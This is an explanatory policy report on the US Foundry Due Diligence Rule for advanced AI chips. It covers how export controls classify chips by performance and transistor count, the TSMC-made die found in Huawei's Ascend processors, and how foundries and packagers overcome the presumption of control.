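# The US Foundry Due Diligence Rule: Transistor Counts and Approved-Designer Lists in Chip Export Controls

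## How advanced chips are made and how US export law classifies them

The Foundry Due Diligence Rule is a US export control on the manufacture of advanced computer chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, published it on January 16, 2025, as *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. It applies to foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, and packagers, which assemble and test the chips. Both must presume that any logic chip from an advanced production process is a restricted AI chip, unless a trusted designer vouches for it or the finished package holds fewer than a set number of transistors. BIS amended the rule in November 2026.

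The rule adds to older controls. In October 2022 BIS began to require a license for sending the most powerful AI chips to China, on the grounds that AI could help China's military design weapons and make faster, better decisions. Those controls identify AI chips by how fast they calculate. This test works for a finished processor with a datasheet, but many foundries never handle the finished processor because of how the industry divides up the work.

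### From design to delivery

A chip begins with a designer. Nvidia, Apple and Qualcomm design chips and leave most of the manufacturing to others. The designer decides how many arithmetic units the chip has, how fast they run, what memory sits beside them and who the likely buyers are. It then turns the circuit into a layout file, commonly in the GDS format, which maps every shape on every layer of the chip. Most of those shapes form transistors, which are microscopic electrical switches, or the wires between them. Logic chips use transistors to process data, while memory chips store it.

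The layout file goes to a foundry. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and South Korea's Samsung run the best-known advanced foundries. A foundry starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and builds circuits on its surface by repeating a few kinds of steps many times. Photolithography prints a pattern with light, etching removes material, and deposition adds it. One wafer usually carries many copies of the same design.

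Each foundry offers several generations of manufacturing technology, known as process nodes. A node's name is a length in nanometers, and a smaller number means more transistors fit into each square millimeter. The number no longer matches a real dimension on the chip, so BIS defines the "16/14 nanometer node" by reference to a chart in the 2016 edition of the *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems*, an industry planning document.

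Around that node, most foundries also changed the shape of the transistor. In a planar transistor, current runs through a flat channel at the surface of the silicon, and the gate, the electrode that switches the current on and off, lies on top. In a non-planar transistor, the channel stands up from the surface as a thin fin or consists of stacked sheets, and the gate wraps around several sides of it. The gate then controls the current better, so less leaks when the transistor is off. The Foundry Due Diligence Rule applies to logic chips made at the 16/14-nanometer node or below and to logic chips with non-planar transistors at any node. This report uses "covered advanced logic chip" for both.

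The foundry knows the node for certain because it runs the process, and it can measure the area of the silicon. Multiplying that area by the number of transistors the node can fit into a square millimeter gives an estimate of the transistor count, often well above the true figure. Performance is much harder for the foundry to establish. It has the layout file, but BIS notes that the foundry's contract with the designer may forbid it to analyze the file, and that a layout is a poor guide to how fast the chip will run.

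A saw or laser then cuts the wafer into dies, the individual pieces of patterned silicon. A bare die is fragile and has no external connections, so a packager mounts it on a base, wires it up and encloses it. SIA (2025), the US semiconductor industry's trade association, lists this "back-end" work of assembly, test and packaging separately from wafer fabrication. A company other than the foundry often does it. TSMC, Samsung and Intel can package chips themselves, but a designer may instead have the foundry send the wafers to an independent packager that the designer has hired directly.

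One package can hold several dies. Today's lithography machines cannot print a single die much larger than 850 square millimeters, so a designer who wants more computing power can put two or more logic dies side by side and connect them closely enough to work as one processor. Most leading AI chips also carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies placed right next to the processor, because AI calculations need data faster than ordinary memory can supply it. BIS began controlling HBM in its own right in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule covers HBM with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimeter of the package or stack.

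So the packager knows how many dies the package contains and whether it includes HBM, which the foundry may never find out. The packager also tests the finished package, usually with a program the designer supplies. The test shows whether the chip works as the designer intended, but not necessarily how its peak performance compares with a legal threshold. The package then goes to the designer or straight to the designer's customer, who mounts it on a circuit board in a phone, car or server.

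### How US law reaches a factory in Taiwan

A die that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a designer in Singapore may never touch American soil. US law can still apply to it, through the foreign direct product rule. BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024) sets out two ways in which this happens for advanced computing chips:

- The chip is the "direct product", meaning the immediate product, of certain technology or software that US export regulations already cover.
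- The chip comes from a plant, or from a "major component" of a plant, that is itself the direct product of certain US technology or software.

Under the second route, a major component is any equipment essential to production, and BIS includes testing equipment. One essential machine is therefore enough, even one built outside the United States, as long as it is a direct product of the specified US technology. BIS holds that nobody can produce advanced chips without US technology, software and tools, which in practice puts every advanced foundry within the route's reach.

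The advanced computing version of the rule applies only to items in particular entries of the US control list, chiefly the entry for AI chips. Those entries depend on performance, so a foundry that misjudges how fast a chip will be may also misjudge whether this version of the rule applies to it.

The rule also used to depend on where the chip was going. In December 2024 it covered chips bound for certain countries, or for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China and similar destinations. It now covers chips bound for anywhere in the world. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis of the November 2026 rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls it a major development that BIS kept this worldwide scope while rescinding most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

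### Control-list entries, licenses and country groups

The foreign direct product rule determines only whether an item is subject to US export regulations, as BIS (2022) explained when it gathered the rule's scattered versions into one section. Whether a shipment needs a license depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

The Commerce Control List classifies goods, software and technology. Each entry gives a code, a technical description and the destinations that require a license. Entry 3A090 covers advanced computing chips. Paragraph 3A090.a covers the most powerful ones, 3A090.b covers a weaker tier, and 3A090.c covers HBM.

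A license requirement means that a company must get permission from BIS before it ships, which BIS may grant or refuse. BIS can make licenses easier or harder to get without changing the control list entry. In January 2026, for instance, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The requirement can also apply to shipments between foreign countries and to transfers within a single country, such as when a foundry in Taiwan sends wafers to a packager there.

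For destinations, the regulations sort countries into lettered groups. A country can belong to several at once.

- Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong. The chip rules treat Macau in the same way.
- Groups D:1 and D:4 contain countries that raise concerns about national security and missile technology respectively.
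- Groups A:1 and A:5 consist largely of US allies and other members of international export control arrangements. Taiwan belongs to neither, so the Foundry Due Diligence Rule names it separately when it gives designers from these places easier treatment.

Many of the chip rules depend on where a company and its ultimate parent are headquartered as well as on the company's address, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm counts as Chinese.

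The Entity List names foreign companies and other parties that the US government considers a threat to its security or foreign policy interests, and shipping controlled items to them requires a license. For some of these companies, BIS has written special foreign direct product rules that reach well beyond AI chips. In October 2023 it listed 13 Chinese companies that were developing advanced computing chips and applied one of those rules to them. A listed company can get around the list by ordering through a company that is not on it. BIS issued a rule in September 2025 to extend the controls to affiliates of certain listed companies, but its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps that rule on hold through January 10, 2027.

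### How the law measures performance

3A090.a rests on two numbers. The first is total processing performance (TPP). AI calculations consist largely of one step repeated an enormous number of times: multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. By industry convention each such multiply-accumulate step counts as two operations. TPP is then

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second) × (bit length of the numbers multiplied),

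summed over all the processing units on the chip.

Suppose a chip has 100,000 multiply-accumulate units, each completing one step on 16-bit numbers at every tick of a 1.5-gigahertz clock. That makes 150 trillion steps per second, and a TPP of 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800. BIS gets the same figure from a datasheet speed of 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or 600 trillion at 8 bits, by multiplying the number of trillions by the bit length. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts. Speed gained by skipping zeros in the data does not count.

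The second number is performance density, which is TPP divided by the relevant die area in square millimeters. That area includes every logic die made on a process with non-planar transistors but excludes memory, so a designer cannot lower performance density by adding HBM. If the example chip has a single die of 600 square millimeters, its performance density is 8.

3A090.a covers a chip that meets either of these tests:

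- TPP of at least 4,800
- TPP of at least 1,600 and performance density of at least 5.92

The latest amendment, BIS's November 2026 rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, seems to have left both tests unchanged. Neither the rule's summary of changes nor Morrison Foerster's list of them mentions a revision to the thresholds.

The density test makes it harder to avoid 3A090.a by lowering a chip's TPP below the first threshold. If the designer slows the example chip to 1.4 gigahertz, its TPP drops to 4,480, but its density is still about 7.5, so 3A090.a still covers it. To escape 3A090.a, the designer would have to spread the same performance over more than 756 square millimeters of silicon, which costs more and would still leave the chip in the weaker 3A090.b tier. BIS added the density test in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) after learning that some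 chips outside its original controls could train AI models nearly as well as the chips those controls covered.

A chip with a TPP below 4,800 is exempt from both 3A090.a and 3A090.b if it is not designed or marketed for data centers. Two chips with identical performance can therefore be classified differently if they are meant for different markets.

### Classifying a chip before it exists

Almost all the information used in these tests comes from the chip's designer. BIS assumes that a chip's speed is the highest value the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, but a foundry with a new order may have no such document except what the customer chooses to send. The designer also decides the clock speed and the intended market.

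Packaging can change how a chip is classified after the die has left the foundry. For example, a single die of 250 square millimeters with a TPP of 1,500 is below every performance threshold in 3A090. Two of them in one package make a processor with a TPP of 3,000 and a performance density of 6, which falls under 3A090.a if the designer intends it for data centers. BIS describes a similar risk, in which a customer orders a modest-looking die from a foundry and hires a separate company to package it into a product that exceeds the limits.

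An honest customer's datasheet can resolve this, but BIS concluded that foundries had no reliable way to tell whether a customer was lying. By then, TSMC had made dies for the Chinese designer Sophgo that matched one found in a Huawei AI processor. BIS used the presumption in the January 2025 rule to address this gap. Without it, a foundry had to determine a die's legal status when it shipped the wafer, before anyone could test the finished chip.

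## The Huawei chips made at TSMC and the warning sign that missed them

Before January 2025, foundries mostly relied on their customers to tell them how fast a chip would be and who would buy it. BIS expected foundries to check those statements against a published list of warning signs, called red flags. In October 2023, it added Red Flag 19 specifically for foundries. A year later, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a die that TSMC had made.

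### Red flags and license requirements

A seller needs a license to send a 3A090.a chip to China, even if nothing about the order looks suspicious. A red flag, by contrast, is only a reason to doubt the customer's account. BIS says that, under its standard practice, a company that comes across a red flag must investigate the circumstances and ask about the end use, end user or final destination. If the answers resolve the doubt, the company can ship without contacting BIS. Otherwise, it should ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a license.

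The foundry therefore made the first decision itself. In its October 2023 rule, BIS encouraged foundries to try to resolve red flags on their own before applying for a license. It also offered an optional model certificate that companies in a supply chain could use to tell one another that US export rules might cover an item. BIS warned that holding a certificate did not end a company's duty to check.

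A foundry could therefore break the law without realizing it, either because it saw no red flag or because it saw one and accepted a false explanation. The license requirement applied in both cases because it depended on what the chip could do and where it was going.

### What Red Flag 19 covered

BIS added five red flags in October 2023. Most concern the customer's history and plans, such as whether its website used to advertise advanced chips or whether it works for Chinese companies involved with supercomputers. Red Flag 19 also concerns the chip. It applied when a foundry knew that it was making an advanced chip for a company headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, and that the finished product would contain both more than 50 billion transistors and HBM.

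BIS wanted criteria based on facts that a foundry already knew or could easily find out, and that strongly suggested a chip was fast enough to need a license. It believed Red Flag 19 met both aims but asked the public to suggest improvements.

The transistor count fits the first aim fairly well. If the rough estimate from die area and process density was below 50 billion, the foundry could stop there. For close cases, BIS suggested using standard design software to estimate the number from the layout file. A foundry that knew several dies would share a package had to add up the transistors on the dies it was making, but it could ignore dies from another foundry. A designer could therefore divide a large processor between two foundries, and neither would have to count all of its transistors.

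HBM is a less suitable criterion because a foundry may never learn whether the package includes it. BIS wrote that Red Flag 19 did not apply if the foundry lacked "knowledge" that an order met the criteria. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a foundry could not avoid the flag simply by refusing to check. But a customer who ordered bare wafers and described a product without HBM could prevent the flag from applying.

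The flag also describes customers more narrowly than BIS's explanation of it does. The explanation covers any company whose ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country, while the flag refers only to the company's own headquarters. A foundry that read only the flag might have concluded that it did not apply to a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm.

### From Sophgo's order to a Huawei processor

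In 2020, the United States cut Huawei off from chips made with US technology. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September of that year, according to *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025), a Reuters report published by Claims Journal.

Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with the bitcoin-mining equipment maker Bitmain, could still order from TSMC. It was not on a US restricted list at the time, as the trade journalist Clarke noted in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*. But TSMC needed a license to make certain advanced chips for any customer in China, so whether the order was lawful depended on the chip. It is not publicly known what Sophgo told TSMC about the chip's performance and purpose.

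According to Asia Times, TechInsights reported on October 9, 2024, that it had found an Ascend 910B, then Huawei's leading AI processor, on a Huawei card for training AI models. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) cited people familiar with the teardown for the firm's finding that TSMC made the die. They were discussing a report that was not public. TechInsights (2025) later confirmed that it had analyzed the 910B's package and die that year.

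By then the Commerce Department had already contacted TSMC to ask whether it was making phone or AI chips for Huawei, the news site The Information reported on October 17. Officials may also have been looking into whether TSMC had done enough to stop Huawei from buying through intermediaries, according to Fortune (2024). TSMC replied the next day that if it had any reason to suspect a problem, it would investigate promptly and contact customers and regulators.

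TSMC then stopped shipping to Sophgo. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Sophgo had ordered chips identical to the one in the 910B, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Halts Shipments to Chinese Firm Sophgo* (2024). Sophgo responded on October 27 that it "has never been engaged in any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei". It also said it strictly followed US export rules and had given TSMC a detailed investigation report to prove it had nothing to do with the Huawei inquiry (Sun, 2024). It did not deny that TSMC had stopped supplying it.

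In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending certain chips to China from the 11th. The order covered AI accelerators and graphics processors designed at 7 nanometers or below (The Hindu, 2024). The department used what export lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, which lets BIS impose a license requirement on a particular company without writing a regulation. Clarke, in *US tells TSMC to halt shipments of advanced AI, GPU chips*, contrasts this with the lengthy process of drawing up a rule. But such a letter binds only the company that receives it, so a Chinese designer whom TSMC turned away could still try another foundry.

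The evidence that TSMC made the die is strong. When TechInsights examined Huawei's newer Ascend 910C in 2025, TSMC did not dispute that the processor contained one of its dies. According to Notebookcheck, TSMC said the die was the same one TechInsights had analyzed in October 2024, not a more recent or more advanced one.

Much less is public about how the dies got from TSMC to Huawei, or whether Sophgo knew where they were going. TheEnergyMag's *Bitmain, Co-Founder Deny Involvement in Reported US Probe on Huawei* (2024) noted that the reporting had not confirmed that Sophgo supplied Huawei directly. Later accounts are often more definite. In a July 2026 letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that Huawei had used "an intermediary shell entity" to place the order. That may be right, but there is less public evidence for it than for who made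 the die.

### How many dies Huawei received

Three estimates are in circulation:

- The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gave a figure of more than 2 million 910B dies, all of them now with Huawei. Its source was US government officials, and it added the words "if true", as Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* shows.
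- Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million chips matching Sophgo's design and that they had probably gone to Huawei. Claims Journal gives no method for this estimate.
- SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, put the number at more than 2.9 million and cited its own data.

These figures are compatible, since the officials' figure is a minimum. But they may not be independent, because the estimates from Heim and SemiAnalysis are close enough that they could rest on the same information. Neither TSMC nor BIS has published a count.

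Even the lower figure is large compared with Huawei's output. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. A 910B uses one of these dies and a 910C uses two, so the processors for both years would need roughly 2 million dies. If SemiAnalysis's figure of 2.9 million TSMC dies is right, Huawei could have built all of those processors from them and had about 900,000 left over. Huawei also used dies from the Chinese foundry SMIC, which was struggling to increase production, and the TSMC orders gave it a stockpile while SMIC caught up.

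### The Entity List and the investigation of TSMC

On January 15, 2025, BIS released the Foundry Due Diligence Rule and a second rule that put 16 companies on the Entity List. BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) names 14 companies in China and two in Singapore. Most have Sophgo, Sophon or a related Chinese name in their company names. PowerAir, one of the Singapore companies, does not, but BIS gave the same reasons for listing it. Some news reports mention 27 companies because BIS added 11 others that day in a separate rule, as the law firm Thompson Hine (2025) explains.

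BIS said that the 16 companies were helping to develop advanced chips that further China's work on weapons and high-tech surveillance, that they supplied Chinese public security agencies, and that they posed "a risk of diversion to Huawei". It did not say in the listing that any of them had passed chips to Huawei. To list them, it needed only reasonable cause to believe that they posed a significant risk. Much of the press coverage went further. The South China Morning Post's *US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor* (2025) reported that Sophgo's chip had been illegally incorporated into Huawei's processor.

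The practical effect is still severe. Anyone who wants to send the 16 companies an item subject to US export rules now needs a license, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. BIS also applied the special foreign direct product rule it had used against other Chinese chip developers in October 2023, so the restriction covers many goods made outside the United States.

TSMC's liability is unresolved. In April 2025, unnamed sources told Reuters that the Commerce Department was investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo and that the company could face a fine of $1 billion or more. Export rules allow a penalty of up to twice the value of the transactions that broke them, so a $1 billion fine would require at least $500 million in such sales. That is about $170 for each of the nearly three million dies, which seems a plausible price for a large 7-nanometer die.

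The legal maximum is a poor guide to what companies end up paying. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to a $300 million penalty for shipping more than $1.1 billion of hard drives to Huawei, according to Claims Journal. That was far below twice the value of the drives. But the officials who took over in 2025 promised tougher enforcement. Jeffrey Kessler, who now runs BIS, told senators at his confirmation hearing that the reports of TSMC chips reaching Huawei were "a huge concern".

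TSMC said it was committed to complying with the law and was cooperating with the department. BIS typically begins a penalty case with a proposed charging letter, which sets out the alleged violations and gives the company 30 days to respond. BIS had taken no public action by the time of the April 2025 report, and it appears to have taken none since. Warren's July 2026 letter still cited that report of a possible fine. Notebookcheck wrote that TSMC "got fined $1 billion", but this seems to be a misreading of the same story.

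### Whether Red Flag 19 would have caught the die

BIS wrote in its explanation of the January 2025 rule that the danger of designers lying about their chips was "not hypothetical", and that it had seen persistent efforts to get around the controls through intermediaries and shell companies. It also identified two weaknesses in Red Flag 19. The red flag gave foundries no guidance on orders for chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors, even though such chips can exceed the limits in 3A090. And a die just under the threshold could end up in a package that exceeds those limits.

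The two-die data-center processor from the previous section shows both problems. 3A090.a covers the package but neither die alone. TSMC's first 7-nanometer process fits at most about 90 million transistors into a square millimeter, so the package's 500 square millimeters of logic would hold at most about 45 billion. Red Flag 19 would therefore not apply, even if the foundry knew everything about the finished product.

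The die that TSMC made for Sophgo is a closer call. Measurements from die photographs put the 910B's main die at about 665 square millimeters, and the TSMC version was presumably about that size. Huawei does not appear to have published a transistor count, but the two counting methods that BIS allowed would probably have given different answers:

- Multiplying the area by the maximum density of the process gives about 60 billion transistors, which is over the threshold.
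- Counting from the layout file would probably have given a lower number. Nvidia's A100, an AI chip that TSMC makes on a 7-nanometer process, has 54.2 billion transistors on 826 square millimeters. At that density, a 665-square-millimeter die has about 44 billion, which is under the threshold.

So TSMC's quickest check should have prompted a closer look, which might have cleared the die. This estimate is rough because transistor density varies considerably between designs, but it suggests that BIS had set the threshold near the size of the chip it most needed to catch.

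The flag also required TSMC to know that the finished product would contain HBM. Huawei's processor did, but TSMC may not have known that. If Sophgo had said that the die was for a product with ordinary memory, and another company did the packaging, TSMC might have had little beyond the layout to suggest otherwise.

Huawei later bore out BIS's worry about packaging when it put two of the same dies in one package to make the 910C, a more powerful processor. At the lower density, the pair would have about 88 billion transistors, well over the threshold. TSMC would have had to count the dies together only if it knew they would share a package.

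Red Flag 19 took effect on November 17, 2023, so it could not have stopped any dies that TSMC shipped before then. The dates of Sophgo's orders are not public.

The badly drawn warning sign does not fully excuse TSMC, however. Heim argued that the design was plainly for AI and that TSMC should not have made it for a company headquartered in China, especially given the risk that it would end up with Huawei. On this view, TSMC had enough information to refuse the order without Red Flag 19. The objection has some force, because the flag was never meant to be a foundry's only check. But Sophgo openly designed AI chips, and not every AI chip needed a license. TSMC had to judge whether this one was fast enough to need one, and much of the information for that judgment came from Sophgo. Under the January 2025 rule, a foundry in that position must start by presuming that the chip is controlled.

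## How the presumption works and how it is overcome

BIS put the presumption in Note 1 to 3A090.a, the control-list entry for the most powerful AI chips. The note took effect on January 16, 2025, and foundries and packagers had to comply from January 31. It did not change the entry's performance thresholds, but it lets only certain companies supply the evidence that overcomes the presumption.

A company can work through the note by asking four questions in order:

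1. Is it acting as a foundry or a packager? If not, the presumption does not apply to it.
2. Is the item a covered advanced logic chip? If not, the presumption does not apply.
3. Has an approved or authorized designer supplied performance figures that put the chip outside 3A090.a? If so, the presumption falls.
4. Will the foundry package the chip itself outside Macau and Country Group D:5, or will an approved packager do so? And can whichever company packages it attest that the finished package passes a transistor test? If both answers are yes, the presumption falls. Otherwise it stands.

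### Which chips and companies the presumption covers

A logic chip is covered if it is made at the 16/14-nanometer node or below, or if it has non-planar transistors. Intel began using fin-shaped, non-planar transistors at 22 nanometers, so a logic chip from that process is covered, while a planar logic chip made at 28 nanometers is not.

The chip's purpose, speed and size make no difference at this stage. A smartwatch processor is covered in the same way as one for training AI models, and the January 2025 rule sets no minimum transistor count. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, on the grounds that they were unlikely to be used for AI training.

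Only foundries and packagers must apply the presumption, and they must do so each time they export or reexport a covered chip or transfer it within a country. A foundry therefore applies it when sending wafers to a packager, and the packager applies it again when sending out the finished chips. A designer or distributor who then sells the chip on classifies it by its actual performance, without the presumption.

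The presumption also does not apply to items classified under the control-list entries for computers and similar equipment containing AI chips. BIS expected the presumption to matter mainly when a foundry ships a chip to a designer or packager.

### What the company must presume, and what follows

The foundry or packager must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and that it is designed or marketed for data centers. Without the presumption about data centers, a customer whose chip had a TPP below 4,800 could escape 3A090.a by saying that it was for gaming PCs. This presumption also rules out two license exceptions, NAC and ACA, which allow some shipments of faster chips without an individual license if the chips are not for data centers.

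If the presumption stands, the company must meet every license requirement for a 3A090.a chip. In January 2025, those requirements covered every destination in the world, so even a delivery from a foundry in Taiwan to a nearby packager needed a license.

The top row of the license requirements table that BIS first published mistakenly applied the worldwide requirement to all of entry 3A090 "except 3A090.a", which left out the chips BIS was most concerned about. On February 14, 2025, BIS published a correction, effective from February 11, that made the row apply to 3A090.a. The correction did not change Note 1, and another part of the regulations already contained the worldwide requirement.

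In the correction, BIS also explained that the license requirement depended on who shipped the chip. A shipper needed a license for every destination if Note 1 applied, and otherwise needed one for a 3A090.a chip only when shipping to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. A foundry sending Germany a chip that was only presumed to be an AI chip therefore faced a stricter rule than a distributor sending Germany an actual AI chip. The November 2026 rule ended the worldwide requirement. According to Morrison Foerster, it restored the requirement for the three country groups and added five countries.

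The presumption can also affect whether US law applies to a chip at all, because the advanced computing version of the foreign direct product rule depends on the chip's control-list entry. A foundry in Taiwan might otherwise argue that an ordinary-looking die was outside that rule and so needed no license. BIS added a cross-reference to Note 1 in the foreign direct product rule, apparently to prevent this argument.

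### Three ways to overcome the presumption

Note 1 sets out three ways to overcome the presumption, any one of which is enough. Paragraph a relies on the designer, paragraph b on the foundry and paragraph c on the packager.

An approved or authorized designer can overcome the presumption by providing a datasheet or other attestation of the chip's TPP and performance density, if the figures show that the chip is not a 3A090.a chip. The designer's status is not enough without these figures.

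Approved designers are those that the US government has vetted and listed. Authorized designers are unlisted companies with headquarters in Taiwan or a country in Group A:1 or A:5. They must not be located in Macau or a D:5 country or have an ultimate parent with headquarters there, and they must agree to give the foundry information to pass on to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). From December 31, 2026, they must also have applied for approval. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date from April 13.

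This is by far the most generous route, because it has no limit on transistors and the designer can use any packager. A graphics chip for gaming PCs with a TPP of 3,000 and a performance density of 8 would meet the numerical test in 3A090.a but be exempt because it is not for data centers. Those two figures don't show the chip's intended market, so the designer would presumably have to state it as well, though Note 1 does not mention this.

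**The foundry's attestation.** If the foundry packages the die itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, it can attest that the finished package passes the transistor test. BIS reasoned that a foundry that does its own packaging knows for certain what is in the package and need not rely on the customer. The foundry does not have to be on the approved packager list to do this, although TSMC, Samsung and Intel all are.

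**The packager's attestation.** An approved packager that packages the chip can give the same attestation. Note 1 does not restrict where the packaging takes place, because BIS relies on its own vetting of the packager. An approved packager with a plant in China might therefore be able to use this route for chips it packages there. It is unclear whether approval of a parent company covers its subsidiaries and their plants, and the Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to confirm that it does.

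Since November 19, 2026, the foundry and packager routes have been narrower for designers that are neither approved nor authorized, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

Official summaries of the ways to overcome the presumption are not always reliable. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed the three ways as approved designers, approved packagers and authorized designers in the introduction to its January 2025 rule, and gave the same list in April 2026. Both summaries count designers twice and omit packaging by the foundry itself, which paragraph b of Note 1 plainly allows.

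No other kind of evidence can overcome the presumption. A foundry can no longer rely on the customer's own description of the chip, unless the customer is an approved or authorized designer. Nor can it rely on its own speed measurements. If it tests a finished chip from an unlisted designer and finds a TPP of 200, far below any threshold, Note 1 gives it no way to use that result, and it has to count transistors instead.

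### The transistor test

The foundry and the packager must apply the same test to the finished package. The package passes if it meets either of these conditions:

- Its package transistor count is below 30 billion.
- It contains no HBM, and its package transistor count is below 35 billion for a shipment completed in 2027, or below 40 billion for one completed in 2029 or later.

A package needs to meet only one of the two conditions, so a package with HBM and 25 billion transistors passes. HBM makes a difference only to packages with 30 billion transistors or more, and only in the years that have a higher limit.

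In 2025 and 2026, a package with 31 billion transistors fails the test even if it has no HBM. The Semiconductor Industry Association described the rule as focused on chips that have more than 30 billion transistors and are packaged with HBM. That may well be a fair account of what worries BIS, but a package doesn't have to meet both conditions to fail.

| Shipment completed in | Limit with HBM | Limit without HBM |
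|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | 30 billion (no higher limit given) |
| 2029 or later | 30 billion | 40 billion |

The gap in 2028 looks like an oversight, since it would be strange for BIS to raise the limit to 35 billion transistors, drop it to 30 billion for a year and then raise it to 40 billion. BIS may have meant the 35 billion limit to last two years, but its explanation of the rule uses the same dates, and the February 2025 correction repeats them. Only the 30 billion limit has no date attached, so it is the only one that clearly applies in 2028, and a foundry that used 35 billion would be guessing what BIS intended.

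The limit that applies depends on when the company completes the shipment, not when the customer places the order. A package without HBM that has 33 billion transistors would fail if shipped in December 2026 and pass if shipped in January 2027. The November 2026 rule appears to have left the limits unchanged, since BIS mentions fewer routes in its summary of that rule but no new transistor limits.

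Paragraph d of Note 1 restates when a foundry must presume that a chip is controlled, but it reverses the test. Read literally, it would make foundries presume that a chip is controlled if the package has *fewer* than 30 billion transistors, which would contradict the foundry and packager routes. BIS clearly meant the opposite, because it wrote in its explanation of the rule that the presumption applies to packages "exceeding" the limit. The paragraph also leaves out authorized designers, although paragraph a includes them. The February 2025 correction reprinted both errors.

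### How to count the transistors

The definition of the package transistor count is not in Note 1. It is among the general definitions near the end of the January 2025 rule, under the name "aggregated approximated transistor count". It depends in turn on a technical note that defines the approximate count for a single die. Together they give

package transistor count = sum, over every covered logic die in the package, of (transistor density × die area).

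Transistor density is the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimeter, and die area is measured in square millimeters. BIS does not provide a table of densities, so the foundry has to use a figure for its own process.

Suppose a package contains a 90-square-millimeter processor die made on a process that fits 200 million transistors into a square millimeter. That die counts as 18 billion transistors. The package also contains a stack of HBM and a die that handles connections to other chips, made on an older planar 28-nanometer process. Neither adds to the count, because the formula includes only advanced logic. If the designer adds a second identical processor die, the count rises to 36 billion and the package fails.

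The count includes every covered die in the package, whoever made it. This closes a gap in Red Flag 19, which let a foundry ignore dies from another foundry. But the company giving the attestation therefore needs information about dies it did not make. A packager can measure a die's area, but it may have to ask the foundry which process it used and how dense that process is. BIS expected the two companies to share this information and said they could verify the transistor count by communicating with each other.

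This area method gives only an upper limit, as it does under Red Flag 19. In close cases, the company can instead estimate the number from the layout file.

It is unclear whether a count from the layout should include "dummy" transistors, which do no computing but keep the pattern even across the die so that steps such as etching and polishing work uniformly. The Semiconductor Industry Association wanted BIS to exclude them. The technical note calls for an estimate of "both active and passive" transistors without defining either word. The natural reading is that dummy transistors count, since they are on the die and can reasonably be called "passive". Including them would affect the outcome only for dies near the limit.

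The new test would have covered the die that TSMC made for Sophgo. The rough estimates given earlier, 60 billion transistors by area and 44 billion from the layout, are both well over 30 billion, and TSMC would not have needed to know whether the product contained HBM. Sophgo could not have used the designer route because it is a Chinese company.

The two-die processor that Red Flag 19 would have missed also fails, because it has about 33 billion transistors even at the lower density of Nvidia's A100.

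### What overcoming the presumption settles

Overcoming the presumption only removes the assumption that a chip is controlled. Whether 3A090.a covers the chip still depends on its TPP, performance density and intended market. BIS did not say that a package with fewer than 30 billion transistors falls outside the entry.

A chip can therefore pass the transistor test and still be a 3A090.a chip. For example, a data-center chip with a single 320-square-millimeter die, made on a process that fits 90 million transistors into a square millimeter, has a count of 28.8 billion and passes. If its TPP is 2,000, its performance density is 6.25, and 3A090.a covers it. A foundry that knew those figures would have to treat the chip as controlled regardless of its transistor count.

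BIS's wording gives some support to a more relaxed reading, in which a foundry only has to count the transistors. BIS wrote that meeting any of the three conditions would allow a customer "to proceed without applying for a license", and that a package below the limit was "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip. But "very unlikely" allows for exceptions, and in the same passage BIS described the conditions as ways to "enhance the credibility" of what the customer says about performance. That suggests the classification is still based on the customer's account, and the transistor count is a reason to believe it.

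The safer conclusion is that a foundry can normally ship a chip that passes, but cannot ignore evidence that the chip is faster than the customer claims. An enforcement case would probably depend largely on what the foundry knew.

The designer route comes closer to settling a chip's classification, because the designer attests to the figures that determine it. Even so, those figures could be wrong, or they could place the chip in 3A090.b, the weaker tier. For example, a data-center chip with a TPP of 3,000 and a performance density of 4 is not a 3A090.a chip, so the presumption is overcome, but the foundry would still need a license to send it to China. Entity List restrictions also still apply.

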